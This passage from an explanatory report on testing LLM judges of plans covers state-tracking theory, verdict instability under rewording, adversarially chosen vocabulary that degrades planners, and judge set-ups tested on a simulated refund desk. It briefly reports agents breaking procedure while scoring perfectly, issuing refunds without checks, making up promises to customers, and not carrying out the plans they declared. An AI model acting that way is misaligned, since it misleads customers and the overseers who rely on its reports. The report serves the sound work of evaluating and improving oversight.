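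Their proofs use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count earlier symbols in a sequence, add and subtract the counts, and compare them. Earlier research showed that, under an idealised model of training, a transformer will generalise to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve. In experiments, transformers have tended to fail on longer inputs when no C-RASP program can solve the task.

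The results cover four classes of planning domain. STRIPS, the third, is the standard way of describing planning problems.

| Domain | What its steps can do | How to tell whether a fact is true | Length generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Make facts true but never false | See whether it was true at the start or any earlier step made it true | Yes |
| Well-formed | Every effect must be a real change | Count the steps that made it true or false | Yes |
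| General STRIPS | Effects may leave a fact as it was | May require finding the last step that affected it | Not expected in some domains |
| Conditional effects | A step's effects may depend on the current state | May require knowing whether a count is odd or even | Not expected in some domains |

The valve with the redundant "open" belongs in the third row. An example for the fourth row is a lamp with a single button that toggles it on and off. If the lamp is initially off, it is on after an odd number of presses. C-RASP programs can count the presses but can't determine in general whether the count is odd.

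Sarrof and colleagues first prove these results for plans that always involve the same objects. They then extend C-RASP so that a program can match an object, such as a ball, by name with the same object in an earlier step. With this extension, they prove the same pattern for longer plans with new objects. The negative results show only that some domains in the last two classes are too hard, so others in those classes may be easy.

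The program counts only the steps before the one it is checking, so it catches a plan that replaces a socket before turning off the power. Checking only which steps are present would miss that error. In the well-formed and delete-free classes, a transformer can therefore learn to detect ordering errors without working through the states one at a time.

### The experiments

Sarrof and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the longer test plans had 101 to 200. Half were valid, so guessing would score 50%. Each model read the starting state, the plan and the goal, and had to give its verdict immediately.

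One domain involved adding coloured balls to bags and removing them. In the well-formed version, a colour could be added only if it was absent and removed only if it was present. The general version allowed redundant additions and removals, as with the valve. Accuracy was nearly perfect on both versions at the training lengths. On plans of 181 to 200 actions with 15 objects, it was still 99.3% on the well-formed version but fell to 63.5% on the general version. Adding objects without lengthening the plans also lowered accuracy on the general version.

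Accuracy stayed higher in the domain with the battery-powered robot. On plans of 180 to 199 actions, it was 98.1% in the well-formed version and 90.1% in the delete-free version. The delete-free accuracy is lower than we might expect from the theorem, but the theorem assumes ideal training.

The last domain was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light on a five-by-five grid switches that light and its neighbours. With conditional effects, the model never did better than guessing, even on plans as short as those in its training. It failed to learn the task at all, which is a broader failure than a theorem about longer plans predicts. Performance on the same puzzle became nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the single "press" action with 512 separate ones. Each applied to a particular light and a particular pattern of lights around it, so its effects were fixed.

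Sarrof and colleagues judged seven of the ten domains in a 2023 planning competition to be well-formed, so the positive results cover many standard problems. But the experiments don't test ordering errors directly. In the ball and light puzzles, the researchers made faulty plans by replacing one action rather than moving it.

### Do large language models do the same?

A small transformer trained on one puzzle may not resemble a commercial judge. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of larger models trained on ordinary text and code. The models read descriptions of objects being put into, removed from and moved between seven boxes, then had to name the contents of one box.

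The models gathered the relevant facts all at once when the question came, instead of keeping a running record of every box. They also marked objects as removed without properly recording which box each had left. From this, Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of failure and tested each on 300 examples.

| Test | CodeLlama 13B loses the object | Llama 3.1 70B loses the object |
|---|---|---|
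| Remove the hat from box 0 when it is actually in box 3, then ask about box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove one of two pills, then ask about the box with the other | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, put it in another box, then ask about that box | 62% | 1% |

The larger model almost always passed the last test, which depends on noticing that the peach was put back after it was removed. It did much worse on the first test, where the removal has no effect. Well-formed domains rule out this kind of step. The mechanism here is a misplaced mark rather than a count, but both studies suggest that any test of a judge should include redundant steps. The case of the two pills also resembles that of the TEACh judge that mistook a second plate for the first.

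Another common error is to report an old value. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) summarises earlier work in which accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, and most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. In the Saturday plan, a judge making this error would treat the power as still off after someone had switched it back on.

### When the theory doesn't apply

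The theorems cover transformers that learn from short plans and answer directly. They don't cover models that write out each state before deciding, or models that use rotary position encoding, as many current language models do to represent word order.

Models track state much more reliably when they write it out. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model that simulates computer code by recording the full state after each command. Most of its many errors on long sequences of swaps began when it invented a wrong command. When the researchers supplied the correct commands, it updated the state reliably for hundreds of steps. A judge has this easier task because the plan already contains the actions. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) also found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when reasoning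 step by step, while older models often started well and failed later.

Armony and colleagues found a similar pattern in planning. In a satellite domain, 96% of plans contained only possible actions when the model was prompted to track state, compared with 44% when it was given just one worked example. Only 17% of the state-tracking plans were fully valid, so most still missed the goal. The 96% may also be too high, because the researchers discarded about a third of all attempts across the study for producing no usable plan.

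Loss of state is unlikely to explain the leak-test error. The test is short, and no step removes the clamp, so tracking the clamp is a delete-free case, the easiest in the theory. A judge only has to notice that no clamping step comes before the dye. Errors on such short sequences more likely come from missing knowledge, a failure to apply it, or too much attention to which steps are present. Loss of state is more plausible in recordings of household tasks, where Hariharan and colleagues suspected trouble with long-range dependencies.

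### Finding the cause

A tester can narrow down the cause by taking a misordered plan that the judge accepted and asking about it in three stages. In the leak test, the questions might be:

1. **The rule alone.** What has to be true of the bowel before the surgeon injects the dye, and why?
2. **The pair of steps.** A surgeon injects the dye and then clamps the bowel below the join. Will the leak test work?
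3. **The whole plan.** Is this plan valid?

The stage at which the judge first goes wrong suggests the cause.

| First wrong answer | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | The judge doesn't know the constraint | Add the rule to the prompt and ask about the whole plan again |
| The pair of steps | It doesn't apply the rule, or it trusts the order on the page | Ask which step must come first, listing the two in both orders |
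| The whole plan | It checks only for presence, or it loses track of the state | Reverse the plan, then vary the number of steps between the pair |

If a judge fails only on the whole plan, varying the plan's length helps separate the remaining causes. A judge that checks only that the steps are present should miss the error in both a four-step plan and a forty-step plan, while a judge that loses track of the state should do worse as the plan gets longer, or when later steps undo and restore the condition.

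The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, because a judge is more likely to apply a rule it has just explained. The tester should also include pairs of steps that can go in either order. Otherwise, a model that calls every pair dependent, as GPT-4o nearly did in CAT-BENCH without explanations, would appear to have learned every rule. Repeating each question several times shows whether a wrong answer is consistent or due to chance.

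Asking the judge to state the rule before adding it to the prompt shows whether the judge lacked the rule or failed to apply it. Adding the rule straight away is quicker, but if the judge then rejects the plan, either explanation is possible.

The results are most useful when a tester adds them up over many plans. Suppose a judge has accepted 40 misordered plans, and fails on the rule in 6 cases, on the pair in 4 and only on the whole plan in 30. Having the judge write out the state after each step would be a better first remedy to try than a longer list of rules in the prompt, because missing knowledge isn't its main problem.

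## How wording changes the verdict

A judge can change its verdict on a plan even when the steps and their order stay the same. The verdict may change between runs of an identical prompt, when the instructions are reworded (for example, from "Is this plan valid?" to "Would this plan work?"), or when the plan itself is phrased differently. To tell whether rewording caused a change, an evaluator first needs to know how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated.

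Three studies provide the best measurements of how an LLM judge's verdicts vary when the judge is rerun or its instructions are reworded. They cover general judging tasks, such as checking facts and comparing chatbot answers. None of them tests judges on plans, so their figures show that a plan judge's verdicts could vary in the same ways, but not how often they would.

### The same prompt, run again

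Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

A judge that prefers the same answer in 43 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 14%, close to the average of 13.6%. But few tasks were near the average. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on 14 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15.

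These figures are probably higher than most users would see, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first between runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than chance.

Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in how a model picks its words, lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts still split evenly on one task.

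Yagubyan's main remedy is to run the judge several times and take a majority vote. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and using eleven runs raised it to 95%. On the unstable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach even 90%.

A majority vote only gives the judge's usual verdict, so a judge that usually accepts the leak-test plan with the clamp step too late will still accept it.

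### The instructions, reworded

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with two judges on ten of the tasks, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Chance would probably account for about one of these changes, since each majority came from only 20 runs. The second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it differed in more than wording.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much larger test, with 880 items, four tasks and 25 judges. Each judge saw each item under two differently worded instructions, and saw the same instructions again as a baseline. One pair asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The loss from rewording is:

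loss = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between reworded prompts

Claude Haiku, for example, always gave the same verdict on a factual statement when the prompt was identical, but only 95.6% of the time when the wording changed, a loss of 0.044. The table gives the average loss over all judges whose baseline was high enough to use.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02? |
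|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Pick the better of two responses | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 0.034 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results, but the loss on coherence is nine times the threshold, so a slightly different one wouldn't change much for coherence.

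Coherence ratings were so unstable mainly because the scale has five points. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most of the changes on the full scale were by a single point, which is still enough to fail a plan that needs a 4 to pass and gets a 3 under one wording.

A low baseline can also make the loss look small, because an inconsistent judge has less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku a second way, through agent software that sent it 50 items at a time. On coherence, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The loss therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although the judge had become less reliable on both measures. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the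 loss when agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

*JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgment. Such a check matters because one template in an earlier, withdrawn version reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent judges look inconsistent. Pairing "Is this plan valid?" with "Does this plan contain an error?" could cause the same problem, since a consistent judge would answer yes to one and no to the other.

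In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found larger effects. They tested five models on 12 datasets, using five wordings of each judging prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each wording as a rater. When they ran an identical prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. With five wordings, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although its results table averages 0.40. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

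The wording sometimes changed which model ranked first. When a judge ranked four models on factual questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one set of dialogues, the ranking was the same with every wording.

After correction for chance, agreement between wordings was slightly lower for yes-or-no verdicts than for verdicts on finer scales. Without that correction, yes-or-no verdicts looked much more stable: the original prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of wordings in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44% on the finer scales. A plan judge as lenient about order as Gemini 3 Pro was in the surgical study could easily produce the same pattern, because a judge that says yes to nearly every plan will have high uncorrected agreement between wordings.

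*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) comes closer to plans, because its judges assess what software agents do. In one example, an agent tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku called this unsafe when the policy said that agents "must not" do it, and safe when the policy said "is prohibited from". Ordering constraints are often written as prohibitions too ("the surgeon must not inject the dye before clamping"), but a single example can't show how common such reversals are.

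### Does voting across wordings help?

Subasic and colleagues recommend asking with several wordings and keeping a score only if more than half of the wordings agree on it. On three datasets, the scores kept this way correlated with human scores at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. Averaging the scores from all five wordings gave 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54.

Much of this improvement seems to come from leaving out difficult items. On scales with more than two values, about 41% of items never reached the required agreement. When Subasic and colleagues put those items back, using the average score for each, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. They also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the benefit may come from asking several times.

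Disagreement between wordings is still a useful sign that a person should look at the plan, and checking for it doesn't have to take five times as many calls. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which first verdicts would differ from the majority, and queried the judge again only for those. This cut the average from five calls per item to about two and recovered 86% of the decisions that full voting would have reached. But neither method will flag a misordered plan that the judge accepts under every wording.

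### The plan, reworded

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 checked 500 plans for ordinary Blocksworld and 500 for Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version with the same logic but misleading names. For example, an action called "succumb" has a precondition called "pain".

| Names in the plan | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans rejected | Youden's J |
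|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 131 of 155 | 281 of 345 | 0.66 |
| Misleading | 3 of 103 | 395 of 397 | 0.02 |

With misleading names, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 100 of the 103 valid plans. Its overall accuracy was still 79.6%, because 397 of the 500 plans were invalid. Rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%.

The figures for ordinary names are less certain. The error counts in the paper imply that GPT-4 judged 412 of the 500 plans correctly (82.4%), but the paper gives 359 (71.8%), and its appendix repeats the mismatch. Even if all 53 unexplained errors were valid plans that GPT-4 rejected, it would have rejected about half of the valid plans with ordinary names, still far below the 97% it rejected with misleading ones. However, the two sets contained different plans, so the names may not explain the whole difference.

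Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step seems to have helped a little. The paper reports that GPT-4 then rejected 72.8% of the valid disguised plans, but the count it gives, 113 of 103, is impossible.

Two newer studies changed the vocabulary of planning problems, but they tested how well models produce plans rather than judge them. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, although each problem's shortest solution stayed the same length.

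In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tested models trained for long reasoning. They first used random English words as names, then names from a small model they had trained to choose the most confusing ones.

| Names in Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 solved | o4-mini solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
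| Chosen to confuse | 33% | 40% |

These models are no longer the strongest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped much less when Corrêa and colleagues replaced names with random strings. Random strings may also be easier to handle than real words, because they don't suggest a wrong meaning.

When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 what the confusing names stood for, it usually answered correctly, and it planned well once the problem used the model's translations. The model could evidently interpret the names and could plan, but struggled to do both at once. If judges have the same difficulty, a company whose procedures use many internal code names could have the judge translate each plan into ordinary language before checking it. This would need testing, because a bad translation could introduce errors.

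Ordinary paraphrase is a much milder change, and it made almost no difference in the test closest to plan judging. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) used recordings of an agent playing a text-based household game. Each recording contained one deliberately inserted error, such as declaring a book ready to be placed before finding it, and the judge had to identify the faulty step. In 285 recordings, another model paraphrased the agent's reasoning at that step. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

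This is only partly reassuring. The judges were told that an error existed and just had to find it, which they did less than 60% of the time. The average can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, since a judge that gets ten recordings newly right and ten newly wrong has the same accuracy as before.

Judges that Xu and Gao had trained on these recordings were far more fragile. In nearly every recording, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, a side effect of how the benchmark's creators had inserted it. The trained judges scored almost 100% on the original recordings. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps without moving the error, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9 points after the same change.

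### Length, layout and tone

Longer plans tend to score higher, as the training runs with How2Judge suggested, but judges respond differently to padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges favoured padded answers, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on its measure of length preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, but warned against generalising from its single rubric. Neither paper tested plans, and together they give little basis for assuming that a particular judge does or doesn't reward length.

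Padding can also affect a judge's explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested small open models and found that 30% to 55% of explanations under the standard prompt echoed the padding in one of the answers. The explanations changed even where the verdict stayed the same.

A judge's verdict can depend on a text's layout as well as its wording. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on texts with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation, and on paraphrased texts. On two of the three benchmarks with both kinds of change, the judges did worst on a layout change. They were also less stable when grading essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes-or-no verdicts. These results are only suggestive, because each test used about ten texts. In a plan, indentation may mark a step as part of the one above, so a tester who changes the layout should check that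 this doesn't change the plan.

Words such as "first", "then" and "finally" are worth testing separately because they make even a wrong sequence sound deliberate. For example, "First replace the socket, then switch off the circuit" sounds more like a considered procedure than the same two steps in a bare list. A confident tone could have the same effect.

### Comparing wording with order

A tester can find out whether a plan's wording or the order of its steps affects a judge's verdict more by changing one at a time. The table shows an example using the socket in the Saturday plan.

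| Version | Text | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Switch off the circuit. Replace the socket. Switch the circuit back on. | |
| Repeat | The same text again | No |
| Synonyms | Turn off the power. Fit the new socket. Restore the power. | No |
| Order words | First, switch off the circuit. Then replace the socket. Finally, switch the circuit back on. | No |
| Reversed mention | Before replacing the socket, switch off the circuit. Afterwards, switch the circuit back on. | No |
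| Swapped steps | Replace the socket. Switch off the circuit. Switch the circuit back on. | Yes |

The "reversed mention" version names the socket first but still has the reader switch off the circuit first. This is useful because a judge that relies on the order of mention may misjudge the plan.

The procedure has three tests:

1. **Repeat test.** Run the judge again on the same plans with the same instructions, and count the changed verdicts. If more than one in ten changes, use the majority of several runs for every version, or find a steadier judge.
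2. **Wording test.** Reword the plans, keep the order of the steps, and count again. Someone should check that every reworded plan still describes the same actions.
3. **Order test.** Go back to the original sentences and swap two steps so that the plan breaks an ordering constraint. Count again.

A program should swap the steps, because a language model asked to write a faulty plan may leave traces in the wording. In Xu and Gao's recordings, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the inserted error in all 311 cases. A judge could pass an order test the same way, without comparing steps. The original sentences should also avoid words such as "then" and "it", which may stop making sense when a sentence moves.

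Suppose a tester starts with 200 valid plans that two judges both accept, and counts how many each judge rejects in each test.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | 6 | 6 |
| Wording test | 36 | 12 |
| Order test | 22 | 126 |
| Wording effect (wording − repeat) | 30 (15%) | 6 (3%) |
| Order effect (order − repeat) | 16 (8%) | 120 (60%) |

Judge A rejects more plans because of a harmless rewording than because of a dangerous swap, so it is judging style more than order. Better wording in the prompt might make its verdicts more consistent, but it would still accept 178 of the 200 misordered plans. Judge B responds mainly to order, but it isn't necessarily a good judge. It still accepts 74 misordered plans, and it might also reject harmless swaps. Checking for that requires a separate test with matched plans.

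The number of plans matters when the two effects are close. Suppose Judge A rejects 8 plans in both the wording and order tests. Then 28 plans fail only when reworded and 14 fail only when misordered. If wording and order mattered equally, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With half as many plans and the same rates, the split would be 14 to 7, which would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

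These counts cover only valid plans that switch from accepted to rejected. It is more dangerous when a misordered plan switches from rejected to accepted, so the tester should also rerun the 126 misordered plans that Judge B rejected, once unchanged and once with order words and a confident tone added. If the judge accepts 5 in the unchanged run and 31 with the new wording, the wording accounts for about 26 acceptances, or roughly one in five of the 126 plans.

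For a judge that gives scores, the tester can compare the average size of the score changes in each test, ignoring their direction. Otherwise, gains and losses would cancel out, and a judge that is very sensitive to wording would appear not to be. Reworded instructions need a separate run with the plans unchanged, because a tester who changes both at once can't tell which one changed the verdict.

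## Setting up a judge and testing it on reordered plans

Setting up a plan judge means deciding what it reads, what question it answers, whether it gets the ordering constraints in writing, whether it checks them one at a time or all together, and how often to run it. Researchers have compared these options mostly on tasks other than ordering steps, so their results only suggest what to try first. Finding out whether a particular set-up catches ordering errors requires swapping steps in valid plans and counting how often the judge flags a problem.

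### A simulated refund desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests judges on a simulated customer-support desk for refund requests. A fixed script acts as the agent and always follows the procedure, which is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy, check eligibility, issue the refund or escalate the case, and reply to the customer. As in a real payment system, the refund tool pays out even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility, so an agent can skip the check and still refund the right amount.

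A program then copied correct runs and introduced one fault into each copy. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. Four of the six types don't change the reply to the customer.

Mohammadi compared two judges using the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, and the same written procedure, which included the rule to confirm eligibility before moving any money. From each run, the reply judge received only the request and the final reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. The step judge received everything the agent did and had to check each step against the procedure. The table shows how often each judge flagged faulty runs, and its paired discrimination, which is that rate minus the rate at which it flagged the correct originals.

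| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply judge flags | Its paired discrimination | Step judge flags | Its paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for a made-up product | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
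| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds a made-up promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply judge could not detect the first four faults, because it received the same text as for the correct run. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them. Detection rates alone would therefore give the false impression that it caught three quarters of the refunds made without an eligibility check.

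The step judge caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs tested, though, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 59% of its alarms would be right.

### Why each fault needs its original

Mohammadi could calculate paired discrimination for the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 correct ones. This measure is 0 when a judge flags faulty runs as often as their originals, as the reply judge did with the first four faults.

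Youden's J would have wrongly suggested that the reply judge could detect a skipped eligibility check. The judge flagged 74% of the refunds without the check and accepted 67% of the correct runs, which gives a J of 0.41 for this fault, but it had no information about the fault. It flagged refunds more often even when the run was correct, flagging 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. The program could skip the eligibility check only when a refund was due, so the faulty runs were all ones the judge tended to flag anyway. J is reliable only when the valid and invalid plans are otherwise alike, which pairing ensures.

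When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply judge's detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

The problem was most extreme with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the step judge's instructions, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its detection rate was 99%, higher than the 14B model's 86%, and its F1 score was a respectable 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty. But its paired discrimination was −0.01. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its explanations were somewhat informative even though its verdicts weren't. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, and another might have worked better.

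### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The reply judge and the step judge had different inputs and different tasks. To separate the effects of these differences, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of input and task with Qwen2.5 14B, this time including 141 correct runs so that every faulty run's original was in the set.

| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Correct runs flagged | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed |
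|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Telling a judge to check each step helps only if it can see the steps. Even then, the instruction matters for some faults and not others. The judge that saw all the steps but was told to judge the reply flagged all 100 refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for a made-up product's policy, and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. Those two faults didn't change the outcome, so a judge focused on the outcome was less likely to flag them. It might miss a misordered step for the same reason if the step did no harm in that run.

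Runs that reach the right result often follow poor procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on a benchmark that checks only the final result, and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Some of these rules were formalities, such as a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

For software agents, a judge can assess either the plan or the record of what the agent did. Approving the plan is not enough if the agent then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents given their own plans to follow carried out all the planned steps in order in only 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

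A judge can see the whole record and still fail to check the reply against it. Mohammadi's step judge missed 41 of the 50 made-up promises, although its instructions required the reply to assert only what the record supports. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found nothing wrong and gave its verdict with 92% confidence. It caught a promised apology voucher all eight times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. A separate question about the reply might have helped, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

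Another choice is whether the judge explains its verdict before or after giving it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested both on answers to medical and scientific questions, using the majority view of three stronger models as the correct verdict. Explaining after the verdict was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, but it made the judge more willing to pass both good and bad answers than explaining first did. Explaining first still seems the better choice for plans, because it lets the judge write out the state after each step, which helped a lot in Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, and because most of the surgical judges were already too willing to pass misordered plans.

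### A skipped step is not a swapped step

None of Mohammadi's six faults puts correct steps in the wrong order. The closest is the refund issued without an eligibility check, but that is a content error, like the missing laboratory results in Ghafouri's test. In a swap, the agent would issue the refund and then check eligibility.

The step judge might well catch the swap, since its instructions say that eligibility comes first, but its perfect score on skipped checks isn't evidence that it would. The correct runs were also short and always followed the same six-step script, so the test provides little evidence about plans with many valid orders.

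### Putting the constraints in writing

The surgical judges had to work out many of the ordering rules themselves, while the refund judges were given theirs in writing. There is good evidence that judges can apply simple written rules. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on single constraints taken from real conversations with chatbots, such as a ban on pronouns. For each of 500 constraints, other models wrote some answers to satisfy it and others to break it. The judges caught 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations and accepted 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant answers, for a J of 0.83 to 0.90.

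These conditions favoured the judges, because the constraints concern form and style, and a deliberate violation is usually easy to spot. Canaverde and colleagues had also used three of the four judges to select the constraints, discarding any on which those three often disagreed.

Judges do worse when the rules are part of a long procedure. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the guidelines for simulated call-centre conversations, including a step-by-step workflow. For each of the agent's turns, the judge had to say which guideline applied and whether the agent had broken it. GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but got every turn right in only 28% to 47% of conversations. GPT-4o caught 51% to 57% of the violations. The violations were particularly hard to catch because Yang and colleagues kept those that another LLM judge had missed.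 The violations changed what the agent did at a step, not the order of the steps.

A written rule helps only if it has one clear meaning. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, judge models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed with each other in more than half of the scenarios. Ordering constraints are usually narrower than principles of good conduct, but they can still be ambiguous. For the Saturday plan, somebody might write either of these:

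- Switch off the circuit before replacing the socket.
- The circuit must be off when work on the socket begins, and must stay off until the work ends.

A judge that applies the first rule literally will accept a plan that switches the circuit off, switches it back on and then replaces the socket. The second rule describes the state of the circuit, not just the order of two steps, so it excludes that plan.

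A reference plan is a weaker substitute for written constraints. *How2Everything*, by Chang and colleagues, tells the judge in its prompt that the reference is sure to work but may not be the only way to reach the goal. This instruction stops the judge from rejecting every variant, but it doesn't specify which differences in order matter.

If nobody can write down the constraints, the tester can at least prompt the judge to check the order of the steps. The judge's prompt in *HINTBench* (2026) has a procedure category that lists skipped checks and steps in the wrong order as separate violations. It also tells the judge to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. Leaning that way will probably catch more errors and cause more false alarms, so the tester has to measure both.

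### One rule at a time or all together

Giving a judge all the rules in one prompt takes fewer calls, but it can change how the judge applies each rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations between people and chatbots, using a simplified version of 57 rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. Each judge assessed every conversation against all the rules at once, and also against each rule in a separate call. The two methods should agree, since a conversation that breaks any one rule should also fail when the rules are judged together. They disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

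When a judge's verdict on a rule changed, it nearly always became more lenient with the larger set of rules. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

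When the judges had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts, but those were already more lenient. This suggests the judges weren't simply losing track of their own findings. The leniency may also be why this format didn't reliably reduce the disagreement, which fell for three judges and rose for two. Training one judge to be consistent lowered its rate of disagreement from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules for the untrained version of that judge, partly to say which ones take priority, removed the disagreement on about a fifth of the conversations and introduced it on 4%.

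Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to check the separate verdicts against, so those verdicts may sometimes be too strict. Some of the growing disagreement probably also arises because false alarms add up over separate calls. The best judge in *SEQUOR* wrongly rejected 9% of the answers that satisfied a single constraint. If a judge had the same error rate on each of ten ordering constraints, and its errors were independent, it would reject 61% of valid plans.

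Zhang and colleagues did have labels, but these came from models rather than people. In seven of eight settings, checking all the criteria in one call was less accurate than checking each one separately. The 3-billion-parameter judge passed answers more often when it checked all the criteria together, especially on criteria in the first half of the list. The 20-billion-parameter judge changed much less.

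Stronger judges may lose even less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two cheaper classifiers on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. Its main conclusions were the same whether the LLM judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once.

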